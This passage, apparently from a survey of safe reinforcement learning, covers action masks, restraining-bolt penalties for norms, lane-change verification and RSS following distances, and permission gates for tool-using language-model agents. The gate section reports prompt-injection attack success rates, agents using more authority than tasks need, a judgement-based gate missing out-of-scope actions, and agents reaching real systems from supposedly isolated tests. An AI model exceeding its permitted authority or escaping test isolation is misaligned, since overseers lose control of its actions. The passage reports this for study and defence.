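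Some disturbances have no known maximum. A drone could always meet a stronger gust than its designer allowed for, so no command is certain to be safe. The mask must then permit commands whose risk is small enough, but small risks add up over a long run. If each permitted command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 steps is about 63%.

### Other routes to the same harm

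Suppose an engineer gives the party robot a new action, "put down". The mask restricts only "serve", so the robot can still put a beer on the table in front of a child. If the reward counts any drink that reaches a guest, the robot is likely to learn to do this, because it earns the same reward as serving the child the beer.

The designer could add a condition to "put down" and review every later addition in the same way. A shield makes the review easier because its rule can refer to the outcome ("no minor has alcohol within reach"). However, the shield covers only the actions and effects in its model.

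Several agents may also do together what none of them can do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of different agents in a company may combine. For instance, one agent may be able to read customer records and another to send email outside the company. If they can exchange messages, they can leak the records. The paper proposes analysing the permissions before deployment to find the combinations that need an approval step or tighter limits.

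### Keeping the mask after training

Agents trained with a mask did much worse in games when researchers removed it. In a safety application, removing the mask also makes the forbidden actions available again, and the agent may never have had a reason to avoid them.

A company might still be tempted to remove a mask, because its sensors and software cost money and take time at every step. It might also lose the mask by accident when it installs a new version of the agent. To prevent that, the designer can place the mask between the agent and the motors, where it stays when the agent changes.

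For one type of mask, this separation does not impair learning. Stolz and colleagues prove that, if a mask scales each command towards the centre of the safe set, the PPO algorithm makes the same update whether the mask is part of the agent or its environment.

### Learning a mask that nobody can write down

In the cases so far, the designer could write a condition for each action. Reboul and colleagues describe a civil engineering case in which nobody can run the simulations needed to check every possible design, so they study an agent that has to discover the mask while it learns the task.

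Each pair of state and action has d numerical features. The mask consists of d hidden weights, one for each feature. An action's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the action is valid if the score is positive. When the agent tries an action, it learns the exact score. If the action is invalid, the episode ends without further reward.

Each attempt gives the agent one equation for the d unknown weights. Suppose d is 2. An action with features (1, 1) scores 0.3, and another with features (1, 0) scores 0.7. The weights must be 0.7 and −0.4, so an action with features (0, 1) would score −0.4. Both attempts were valid, and the agent now knows that this third action is invalid without having tried it.

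After d attempts with independent features, the agent knows the whole mask. An agent that never repeats a known mistake therefore makes at most d invalid attempts. Reboul and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid mistakes in every task. Over T episodes of H steps each, with at most 1 unit of reward per step, the expected loss in the worst case is at least

(H / 4) · min(T, d − 1)

The example behind this result is like a room with many doors, where only one leads on and the others end the episode. Trying one door gives no information about the rest, so the agent can only guess, and on average it tries about half the doors.

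Reboul and colleagues reduce the reward lost to experiments with an algorithm that plans where to run them. In one example, the agent can test the same actions at the start of an episode, where a failure loses all the reward, or at the end of a longer route, where it loses only the last step's reward. The algorithm chooses the longer route.

This saves reward, but a failed attempt violates a safety rule whenever it happens. An agent that must learn a safety mask should make its mistakes in a simulator, or start from actions that someone has already checked.

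Reboul and colleagues tested something like the second option on 1,000 small random tasks, each with ten states and five actions. The agent knew the mask of an earlier task and a limit on how far the new mask could differ from it. It lost much less reward than an agent that started without that knowledge, although the advantage shrank as the permitted difference grew.

These results depend on exact feedback. A real safety test may be noisy, or it may show that something went wrong but not how badly. The features also have to be right, since the agent relies on them to judge actions it has never tried.

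Written rules can also reduce the number of mistakes. In one test, Han and colleagues used an agent that already had the conditions for each action. After training on a single forbidden move, it became less likely to make four moves that the same rules exclude. When another agent treated the violation as a penalty, only the move it had seen became less likely.

### Continuous actions need a computed safe set

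When commands are continuous, such as a drone's thrust, a mask must compute the set of safe commands whenever the state changes, because it cannot check every possible command individually.

Consider a vehicle in a corridor that ends at position 1. A command a between −1 and 1 moves it by 0.2 · a, and wind may push it up to 0.02 further. At position 0.9, the vehicle avoids the wall for certain only if

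0.9 + 0.2 · a + 0.02 ≤ 1

so the safe commands run from −1 to 0.4. At position 0.95 they run only to 0.15.

When a system has several controls, the safe values of one depend on the others. In a simplified drone with two rotors, the sum of the two thrusts lifts the drone and their difference tilts it. Stolz and colleagues found that they often could not compute a safe set for this drone when they required a separate range for each rotor, because no pair of ranges fitted the true safe set well. The drone may still have a safe command at such a dead end, which results from how the mask describes safety.

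They therefore use a more flexible shape called a zonotope, which is defined by a centre and a list of directions. It contains every point reachable by starting at the centre and adding each direction multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. On average, the safe set made up 28% of the possible commands for the two-rotor drone and 25% for a drone with four controls.

The agent's choice must then end up inside the set. Stolz and colleagues compare three ways to ensure this. The drawbacks below come from a simulated walker with six joints, where the mask enforced a power limit.

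| Method | How it works | Computing time compared with no mask |
|---|---|---|
| Generator mask | The agent chooses the multiples of the directions | 1.6 times |
| Ray mask | Software scales the agent's command towards the centre | 2.7 times |
| Distributional mask | Software draws commands from the part of the agent's distribution that lies inside the set | About 170 times |

The distributional mask is slow because it finds each command by a random walk. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of controls, so six joints require 216 steps per command. The generator mask needs little computation, but with 36 directions the agent had to choose 36 numbers to control six joints. This probably explains why it earned less reward than the ray mask (about 1,440 against 1,940).

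Obtaining the safe set may be harder than using it. For the drones, it required modelling their motion and solving an optimisation problem. Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that computing a precise set may take more time than it saves in training, but they consider the extra time often acceptable if the set provides a safety guarantee.

The shape also limits what a mask can permit. A zonotope is convex, so it contains every point between any two of its points. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a convex set that contains both options also contains the course straight into the obstacle, so the mask has to exclude one of the two safe sides.

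Theile and colleagues offer an alternative for cases where software can test whether a command is safe but cannot describe the whole set of safe commands. They train one neural network to generate commands that pass the test and a second to choose among them. They tried the method on a robot arm among obstacles, where the test was perfect, and on a path-planning task, where it was approximate. The method outperformed projection and methods that adjust a penalty during training, especially with the approximate test. They do not aim to guarantee safety, since the first network may still generate a command that fails the test.

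### Permissions for agents that use tools

A language model acts by producing text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10 to the power 500 possible texts of 100 tokens, so no mask can check them all. Developers can more easily control an agent's tools, which are programs it can call to read a file, send an email or issue a refund. Most work on limiting the authority of tool-using agents enforces the limits outside the model, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026).

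The set of tools an agent can see is the closest equivalent of the availability function A(s). *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats this set as the agent's standing authority. Under that proposal, a high-risk tool appears only when the task requires it and the agent is authorised to use it.

Hiding tools is a coarse control, because an agent that may refund £10 perhaps should not be able to refund £10,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which permissions can apply: which tools are visible, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the call contains (such as the recipient or the amount), how much data the call returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. It also recommends counting the legitimate calls a system refuses, as well as the attacks it stops.

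Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate that checks every tool call before it runs. The gate lets a call through only if all four of these conditions hold:

- At least one rule permits this kind of call.
- Every requirement that applies is true.
- No prohibition applies.
- The software can evaluate all the relevant rules without an error.

The rules can refer to the past through "previous", "once" and "since", much like the formulas of a pure-past mask. For example, an agent may exchange a customer's order only if the order belongs to that customer and the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. A statement in a tool's output that the customer has agreed does not count as evidence. The gate also records each call before the call runs, so an agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while the first result is still unknown.

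Like a post-posed shield, the gate acts after the model has chosen, but it refuses a forbidden call instead of replacing it. Sankar and colleagues prove that every call the gate allows satisfies the written rules. They say the guarantee also depends on the gate receiving accurate information and on every consequential call passing through it.

The two tests used five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. One covered customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. In the other, attackers tried to give the agent harmful instructions, either directly or hidden in material it read. The table shows results for a gate that explained each refusal to the agent.

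| Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 |
| Customer service: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Attacks: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attacks: hidden attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Attacks: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The customer-service result is more encouraging, because the gate stopped every forbidden call and the small fall in completed tasks was not statistically significant. In the attack test, the gate let the agents read but not change anything, so most ordinary tasks failed along with the attacks. Telephone customer service was an exception because its ordinary tasks rarely require changes. The agents completed about 75% of those tasks with or without the gate, while the share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

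The gate cannot stop harm in the agent's reply. When attackers tried to obtain a harmful reply in customer service and travel, they succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the gate and 41.0% without it. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the rules are correct. A language model drafted them from the written policies, people corrected the drafts by hand, and the rules cover only the parts of the policies that a tool check can enforce. A gate doesn't help if an agent finds a way around it, and in 2026 AI agents reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated.

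Other gates rely on a model's judgement instead of written rules. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites two evaluations of such a gate in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In Anthropic's test, the gate missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In a stress test, outside researchers found a miss rate as high as 81%, and 36.8% of the actions fell outside the gate's scope.

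Training can reduce the number of forbidden calls that reach a gate. Tu and Tu trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks. The reward rose when the model completed a task and fell when it used more authority than the task needed or attempted an action that the system blocked. In the best of three training runs, the share of episodes in which the model used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% on 500 new tasks.

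The improvement did not carry over fully to unfamiliar tasks. On an outside benchmark, the model chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in 45.2% of cases before training and 45.0% after. When it was also instructed to use as little privilege as possible, the rate fell from 41.2% to 37.9%. Training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on the benchmark, lowered the rate without the instruction to 38.1%. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission gates because training cannot guarantee that the model will stay within its authority.

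## Rules an agent must be able to break

A mask suits a rule that the agent should never break, but many everyday rules are not like that. Two rules may conflict, so that keeping one means breaking the other. A rule may have exceptions. Some rules, such as the duty to apologise for being late, apply only after a person has broken another rule.

Researchers call such rules norms because they describe what ought to happen and people can violate them. In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, O(a | b) means "a is obligatory when b is true" and F(a | b) means "a is forbidden when b is true".

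### Duties that arise from a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only once someone has broken another duty. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) uses the standard "gentle murder" example, which has two rules, "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently".

| What the person does | Breaks "do not kill"? | Breaks "if you kill, kill gently"? |
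|---|---|---|
| Does not kill | No | No |
| Kills gently | Yes | No |
| Kills cruelly | Yes | Yes |

Under the rules "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently", a gentle killing is better than a cruel one. Joining the rules into one formula loses this ranking, because the combined formula is logically equivalent to "do not kill" alone. Both killings break it, so an agent that receives one penalty for breaking it has no reason to prefer the gentle one. A restraining bolt can preserve the ranking by giving each rule its own formula and penalty.

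A mask would remove both killings, which is correct as long as the agent can do something else. Neufeld describes a self-driving car that cannot. It planned its route without considering the local rules, and a one-way road has led it to a private road that it may not enter. Driving on and reversing would each break a rule. If the car may not stop there either, a strict mask leaves it with no available action.

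Neufeld uses the term "normative deadlock" for a situation in which every available action breaks a rule. A strict mask then leaves the agent with no action to take, even if the mask's sensors and formulas are all correct.

### Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

A bolt that rewards compliance at every step gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports agents that got stuck in cycles for this reason.

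They also worked through a small example in which no reward helps, however large. A merchant is in an area where bandits attack. It can fight its way out and walk to a market, passing a rock with ore and a tree with wood. Collecting an item earns 50 and delivering it earns 100, but the merchant is forbidden to take the wood. It can also stay and keep trying to escape, which always fails. After 15 attempts the episode ends and the merchant loses 50.

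Suppose the bolt pays r for each step that complies, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The merchant leaves the wood alone only if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.1

It goes to the market instead of staying with the bandits only if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸ · (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) ≈ 60.0

No value of r meets both conditions. A reward large enough to protect the tree also makes staying with the bandits worthwhile, because the agent collects the bolt's reward for 15 steps if it stays and for only 10 if it walks to the market.

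Neufeld and colleagues therefore designed the normative restraining bolt. It is a list of pairs (ψ_i, −r_i), where ψ_i describes a violation and r_i is a positive number. At each step the agent receives

R′ = R − Σ r_i, summed over every violation i that occurs at that step

In the merchant example, any penalty above 103.1 now works, because staying with the bandits no longer earns anything. The design follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson's idea, published in 1958, that breaking an obligation necessarily brings a sanction.

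The formulas can describe violations of three kinds of obligation:

| Obligation | What the agent must do | When a violation occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Do a whenever b is true | b is true and a is false |
| Maintenance | Once b is true, keep a true until a deadline | a becomes false before the deadline |
| Achievement | Once b is true, make a true at least once before a deadline | The deadline arrives first |

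Neufeld and colleagues also reset the automaton after each violation, so a party robot that served a child two beers would pay two penalties.

### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested the bolt on a larger map with two danger areas. Without any norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight the bandits in both areas. They then added two rules:

- Do not enter a danger area (penalty 5).
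- If bandits attack you in a danger area, give up your goods (penalty 120).

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant had to keep moving towards the market and could not get there without crossing one of the danger areas. After 5,000 training episodes, it crossed that area and gave up its goods. It then went around the other danger area, although the route through that area had more resources.

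A mask that blocked every move into a danger area would have left this merchant unable to go forward. The reset was also necessary. Neufeld and colleagues note that without it the merchant would have entered the avoidable area too, because after the first violation it would have incurred the penalty either way.

The bolt handles an exception by cancelling a penalty. In another test, the merchant lost 100 for taking wood but got the 100 back if it had no wood at the time, and it learned to take wood exactly once.

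Neufeld and colleagues chose these penalties by trial and error. They report one path for each set of rules and do not count violations over repeated runs, so the tests show that the bolt can express exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations, but not how reliably agents learn to follow them.

### Computing the penalties from a ranking

Designers usually know which rule matters more, but not whether its penalty should be 5 or 50. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) let the designer rank the norms and use an algorithm to set the penalties. They call the result an ordered normative restraining bolt.

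Their method treats each norm as a separate objective. Let v_i be 1 if the agent violates norm i at a step and 0 if it does not. The agent learns separate Q-values for −v_1, …, −v_N and for its ordinary reward R, and it chooses actions by the weighted sum

R − r_1 · v_1 − … − r_N · v_N

The algorithm looks for the smallest penalties r_i that produce what Neufeld and colleagues call a prioritised compliance policy. Such a policy has the fewest expected violations of the highest-priority norm among all possible policies. Ties are broken by violations of the next norm, and so on down the list, then by the ordinary reward.

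They prove two results about violations:

- **Without a ranking.** If every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm.
- **With a ranking.** The norms may conflict. A prioritised compliance policy always exists, and with the computed penalties every optimal policy is one.

Both results concern the best policy, so they do not cover violations during training. That policy minimises a discounted count of violations, in which later ones matter less. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96 of an immediate violation, so the agent may commit two later to avoid one now.

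In one test, the merchant's highest-priority norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its other norm was to avoid danger areas. With only the danger norm, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms, it crossed the unavoidable danger area, stayed out of the other one and reached the market before sunset.

The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a danger area, so the more important norm has the smaller penalty. The simplified example below shows how this can happen. Its earnings are invented, both routes reach the market in time, and there is no discounting.

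| Merchant's plan | Earnings | Late? | Danger areas entered | Total after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | Yes | 0 | −15.5 |
| Cross only the unavoidable area | 45 | No | 1 | −12.5 |
| Cross both areas | 100 | No | 2 | −15.0 |

The plan with one danger area has the highest total, as the ranking requires. The penalty for lateness can be small because the merchant already earns money by going to the market. The danger penalty must be larger to outweigh the extra 55 that the merchant could earn by crossing the avoidable area. If the designer swapped the two penalties, crossing both areas would have the highest total, 69.

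For the pacifist rules, the algorithm found that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough, compared with the 5 and 120 that Neufeld and colleagues had chosen by hand.

Separate Q-values also let a designer suspend a norm without retraining the agent. Neufeld and colleagues banned the merchant from taking wood, but from step 15 they allowed it to take wood if it had none. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from a later one, and then obeyed the ban again.

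The main drawback is that computing the penalties can take a lot of computation. The algorithm may have to consider as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is more than a million for two actions and 20 states. For the two ranked norms, the calculation took about two and a half hours on a computer with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The algorithm is also a form of value iteration, which uses the probabilities of moving between states, so the designer needs a model of the environment to compute the penalties, even though the agent can learn without one.

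### When a strict ranking keeps the car in the garage

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out a problem with strict rankings of norms. Suppose the highest-ranked norm for a self-driving car is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of collision, but a car left in its garage may face none. A strict ranking therefore keeps the car parked, however small the risk and however urgent the journey.

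Their alternative lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one. They score each trained policy by

average reward ÷ highest possible reward + Σ b^(w_i) · c_i

where c_i measures compliance with norm i on a scale from 0 to 1, w_i is larger for more important norms, and b controls how strict the ranking is.

Suppose a change in the penalties lowers compliance with the higher norm (w = 2) by 0.01 and raises compliance with the lower norm (w = 1) by 0.2. With b = 10, the score loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 and gains 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the change is worthwhile. With b = 100, it loses 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 and gains only 100 × 0.2 = 20. As b grows, the score approaches a strict ranking of the norms.

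Software then searches for the penalties that give the best score. Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10 and tried 100 settings for each set of norms, with penalties between 50 and 5,000. Searching this way makes the method practical for agents that use neural networks, but the earlier guarantee no longer applies, because the search may miss the right penalties and the network may not learn the best policy for them.

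They tested the method in a small version of Pac-Man, where the player can earn 200 points by eating a frightened ghost. There were three norms:

- *Vegan*: do not eat ghosts.
- *Hungry*: eat a ghost before your score reaches 100.
- *Penalty*: if you eat a ghost, stop for one turn.

*Hungry* conflicts with *vegan* and outranks it, so the agent should eat exactly one ghost. *Penalty* is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The table shows average violations per game for agents trained with PPO on prepared game features, such as the ghosts' positions. A dash means the norm was not in force.

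| Norms in force | *Hungry* | *Vegan* | *Penalty* | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 3.644 | 3.388 | 85% |
| *Vegan* | – | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| *Hungry*, *vegan* | 0.036 | 1.032 | – | 82% |
| *Hungry*, *vegan*, *penalty* | 0.033 | 1.099 | 0.003 | 90% |

With all three norms, the agent ate about one ghost per game and almost always stopped afterwards. These figures are averages over 20 trained agents that each played 10,000 games, so they are much stronger evidence than the merchant's single paths. Violations were rare, but even the agent with only the *vegan* norm ate a ghost about once in 200 games.

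The results also depended on the learning algorithm. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, broke *hungry* in 41% of games when *vegan* was also in force, and won only 18%. DQN agents trained on images of the game failed to learn the conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between missing a chance to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty.

### A mask that permits the least bad action

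*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) presents a mask that relaxes its rules in a deadlock, when they would otherwise leave the agent no available action. The mask uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it.

The supervisor checks each action against the norms and removes those that break any of them. If no action is left, it counts the violations that each action would cause and offers the actions with the fewest:

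A′(s) = the actions with no violations, if there are any; otherwise, the actions with the fewest violations

For example, when bandits attack the pacifist merchant, it is already in a danger area, so every action breaks the rule against being there. Fighting and trying to escape also break the rule requiring it to give up its goods. The supervisor counts two violations for each of these actions and one for giving up the goods, so it offers only the option of giving them up.

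This removes the dead end but does not settle which violation is the least bad. Two trivial violations are worse than one serious one if violations are simply counted. Neufeld lists weighted violations as future work.

The supervisor also considers only the current step, so it can choose an action for the car at the private road but cannot stop the car from taking the one-way road that leads there. In earlier Pac-Man experiments that Neufeld describes, every violation under the supervisor happened in a deadlock. The agent had trained without the norms, so it had never learned to avoid deadlocks.

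*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore uses the supervisor during training to penalise violations instead of blocking them. In one version, the agent finds the actions with the smallest expected penalty, then chooses among them by their ordinary rewards. No reward can outweigh the penalty in this version, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

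However, the agent received the same penalty whether it broke one norm or two. The pacifist merchant therefore fought the bandits, which broke both norms but let it keep its goods. In 2024 Neufeld added the number of violations as a tie-breaker, and the merchant gave up its goods instead.

In a further test, Neufeld put four danger areas on the map. After the first, the merchant could either enter the second or go around it and then have to cross the other two. It learned to enter the second, breaking the rule twice instead of three times. A supervisor that judged each step separately would have blocked that choice and caused an extra violation. A shield plans ahead, but its software would only report that the rule cannot be enforced on this map.

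### Writing the exceptions into a mask

A defender of strict prevention can reply that the designer knew about all these exceptions in advance and could have written them into the mask. For the pacifist merchant on the original map, these conditions would be enough:

- "Enter a danger area" is available only if there is no other way to the market.
- "Fight" and "try to escape" are unavailable while bandits are attacking.

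This mask creates no dead ends on that map, and the merchant never fights, even during training. The wood exception is just as easy to write, because the mask can allow "take wood" only while the merchant has no wood.

Masks can also enforce contrary-to-duty obligations, because their formulas can refer to past violations. Suppose the party robot's camera mistakes a child for an adult and the robot serves the child a beer. If a later reading corrects the mistake, the mask could remove every action except "call an adult" until the robot has called one.

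Some exceptions require more information than others. The wood exception depends only on what the merchant is carrying, but an exception for when "there is no other way to the market" requires a map. With four danger areas, the mask would also have to compare the number of violations along each route. A designer with that information can write the exception into the mask, and a designer with a model can have software compute it.

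The disagreement is therefore mainly about unforeseen situations, where a mask may block the action people would want or leave the agent no action at all. A bolt always leaves the agent a choice, but that choice depends on penalties the designer set for other situations.

In the simplified merchant example, suppose the route through the unavoidable danger area earns 30 instead of 45. Its total falls to −27.5, which is worse than the −15.5 for staying near home. If the richer route has become equally unprofitable, the merchant stays near home and breaks its highest norm, even though the designer has not changed the ranking. The supervisor's count does not depend on earnings, but it does depend on how the designer divides up the rules. If the designer splits one prohibition into two that cover the same act, a single violation counts twice.

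### Breaking a rule for profit

An agent that weighs violations against rewards may also break a rule when it has a lawful alternative. In the same example, crossing the avoidable danger area would earn the merchant an extra 55, which is less than the penalty of 57.5. If a rise in the price of ore increases the extra earnings to 60, the merchant does better to cross, even though no emergency or conflict forces it to.

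The bolt applies the same penalty whether the merchant enters a danger area out of necessity or for profit. A designer can raise the penalty to prevent the profitable violation, but must then raise the penalty for arriving late, or the merchant may stay at home. A strict ranking avoids this trade-off, since no reward can compensate for an extra expected violation, but it also keeps the car in its garage. To let the car drive, a designer has to accept some risk of a collision in return for the benefits of the journey.

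An agent may also be able to exploit an exception by bringing about its condition. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking. For example, if the merchant may take wood whenever it has none, it could drop its wood and take more. A larger penalty would not prevent this, because the bolt would not register a violation. A mask with the same exception would also permit it.

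## Driving: why some manoeuvres must be unavailable

When the merchant broke a norm, it lost some points and carried on. A car that pulls into a gap that is too small may kill someone. The argument for making such manoeuvres unavailable has three premises:

- Nobody can undo a collision.
- An agent that learns from penalties has to collide before it learns that collisions are costly.
- A risk that looks small for one decision adds up over many decisions.

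A penalty can only change what the agent does afterwards, so it does not help people the agent has already hit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that unconstrained exploration during training keeps reinforcement learning out of many safety-critical applications.

Small risks add up over many decisions. Suppose a car makes one decision per second, each with a one-in-a-million risk of collision. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make 36 million decisions and have about 36 collisions a day. To have only one collision a year, the fleet would need a risk of about 1 in 13 billion per decision.

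The premise about learning does not hold in a simulator, where the agent can collide as often as it needs to without hurting anyone. The other two premises still apply once the car is on the road. A designer could therefore train with penalties alone and add a mask before the car leaves the simulator, although agents tend to perform worse with a safeguard that is introduced only after training.

To show by testing that the trained planner needs no mask, the designer would need about 39 billion independent decisions without a collision. If a planner makes n such decisions, its collision rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, and the rate here must be shown to be below 1 in 13 billion. A simulator might run that many decisions, but the result would apply only to traffic like the simulated traffic. If no simulated driver ever brakes hard, the test doesn't measure how the planner behaves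 behind one who does.

### How software masks a lane change

A learning planner can choose only among a few manoeuvres, such as keeping its lane or moving one lane left or right, and leave the steering to other software. *Driving Decision and Control for Autonomous Lane Change* (2019) describes a similar split, in which one layer decides whether a lane change is safe at that moment and another carries it out.

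Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018) combined such a planner with formal verification in *High-level Decision Making for Safe and Reasonable Autonomous Lane Changing using Reinforcement Learning*. Their DQN agent received 13 numbers describing the traffic situation and learned to stay close to a desired speed on simulated motorways. The verification step limited the agent to safe actions. The agent learned the task without causing collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based driver.

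Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) used recorded motorway traffic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. Their software compared each planned motion with all the positions the surrounding vehicles might occupy. They report that their agents caused no collisions during or after training. This claim does not cover collisions caused by the recorded vehicles, which cannot react to the agent and may run into it from behind.

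The following example shows how such a check works. An automated car driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs three seconds to move into the left lane, where another car is approaching from behind at 35 m/s.

1. **Sense the surrounding vehicles.** The sensors measure the position and speed of each one. The approaching car is 60 m behind.
2. **Bound where each may be.** If the approaching car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s², it will travel between 69 and 114 m in three seconds.
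3. **Test whether a safe manoeuvre exists.** The automated car travels 90 m, so the gap shrinks by at most 24 m, to 36 m. Suppose the other driver keeps accelerating for one more second before reacting, then brakes at 4 m/s². The gap shrinks by another 33 m, which leaves about 3 m.
4. **Offer only the lane changes that pass.** The software repeats the test for the other vehicles nearby. It offers "change left" to the planner only if the manoeuvre passes every test.

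The result depends heavily on what the software assumes about the two cars. The table gives the smallest starting gap that passes.

| Assumption | Smallest starting gap |
|---|---|
| The approaching car holds its speed, and its driver brakes one second after the lane change | 23 m |
| The approaching car accelerates until its driver brakes, one second after the lane change | 57 m |
| The same, but the automated car also makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s² as soon as it is in the lane | 241 m |

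A mask that required a gap of 241 m would block nearly every lane change on a busy motorway, while one that required 23 m would allow a collision if the approaching driver sped up. Even the strictest mask relies on the other driver eventually braking, because no gap is large enough otherwise.

Designers can permit more lane changes by predicting what other drivers are likely to do instead of allowing for everything they might do. *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a safety supervisor with a regret-based model of how people decide to change lanes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* also uses prediction, because methods that offer guarantees often rely on idealised models that fit real, unpredictable traffic poorly. But a permitted manoeuvre can end in a collision if another driver does something that was predicted to be unlikely.

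Other researchers use penalties. *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change* (2024) presents a Lagrangian method, in which the training software raises the penalty while the agent's average safety cost is above a set limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer doesn't have to guess the size of the penalty, but a limit on the average does not rule out individual collisions. The paper also claims to be the first to use safe reinforcement learning for lane changes, overlooking the work from 2018 to 2020 described above.

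These lane-change studies, from 2018 to 2024, show how designers can build the check, but not how well 2026 planners would drive with it.

### The minimum following distance

A mask must also limit how closely the car follows the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of mathematical safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

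The RSS following distance comes from a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The minimum distance is the stopping distance of the rear car minus that of the front car:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is its guaranteed braking and B is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The formula requires B to be at least b, since otherwise the cars could touch before they stop.

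Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

- At its original speed, the rear car covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 m during the response time.
- Accelerating adds 0.25 m and raises its speed to 31 m/s.
- Braking from 31 m/s takes 31² / 8 ≈ 120.1 m.
- The front car stops in 30² / 16 ≈ 56.3 m.

The minimum distance is therefore 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 m, which the rear car covers in 2.6 seconds. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

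| Change | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| The response time is 1 second | 103 m |
| The rear car does not accelerate during the response time | 71 m |
| The rear car can guarantee braking at 6 m/s² | 39 m |
| The rear car can guarantee braking at only 3 m/s², perhaps on a wet road | 119 m |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| The front car hits an obstacle and stops dead | 135 m |

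A car that keeps 79 m behind another is safe only under the original assumptions. It could not stop in time if the front car hit a stationary lorry, or if a wet road reduced its own braking to 3 m/s².

The formula defines the mask. While the gap is larger than d, the planner may choose any acceleration up to 2 m/s². Once the gap is smaller, the mask leaves only braking at 4 m/s² or more. The response time has to cover the whole delay between the front car's braking and the rear car's, including the wait until the software next checks the gap.

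Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim of RSS as a set of rules with a mathematical proof that a car following them avoids collisions. For cars following one another, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a computer-checked proof using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof carries over to program code generated from the model, and monitors measure how closely simulated cars match the motion the proof assumes. If a car's motion doesn't match, the theorem does not cover that situation, even though its proof is correct.

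The choice of numbers is partly a social question. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and argues that each society decides where assertive driving becomes aggressive. According to the paper, the promise of RSS is zero accidents if every car follows the rules, but a mask controls only one of those cars.

### A fallback for every permitted manoeuvre

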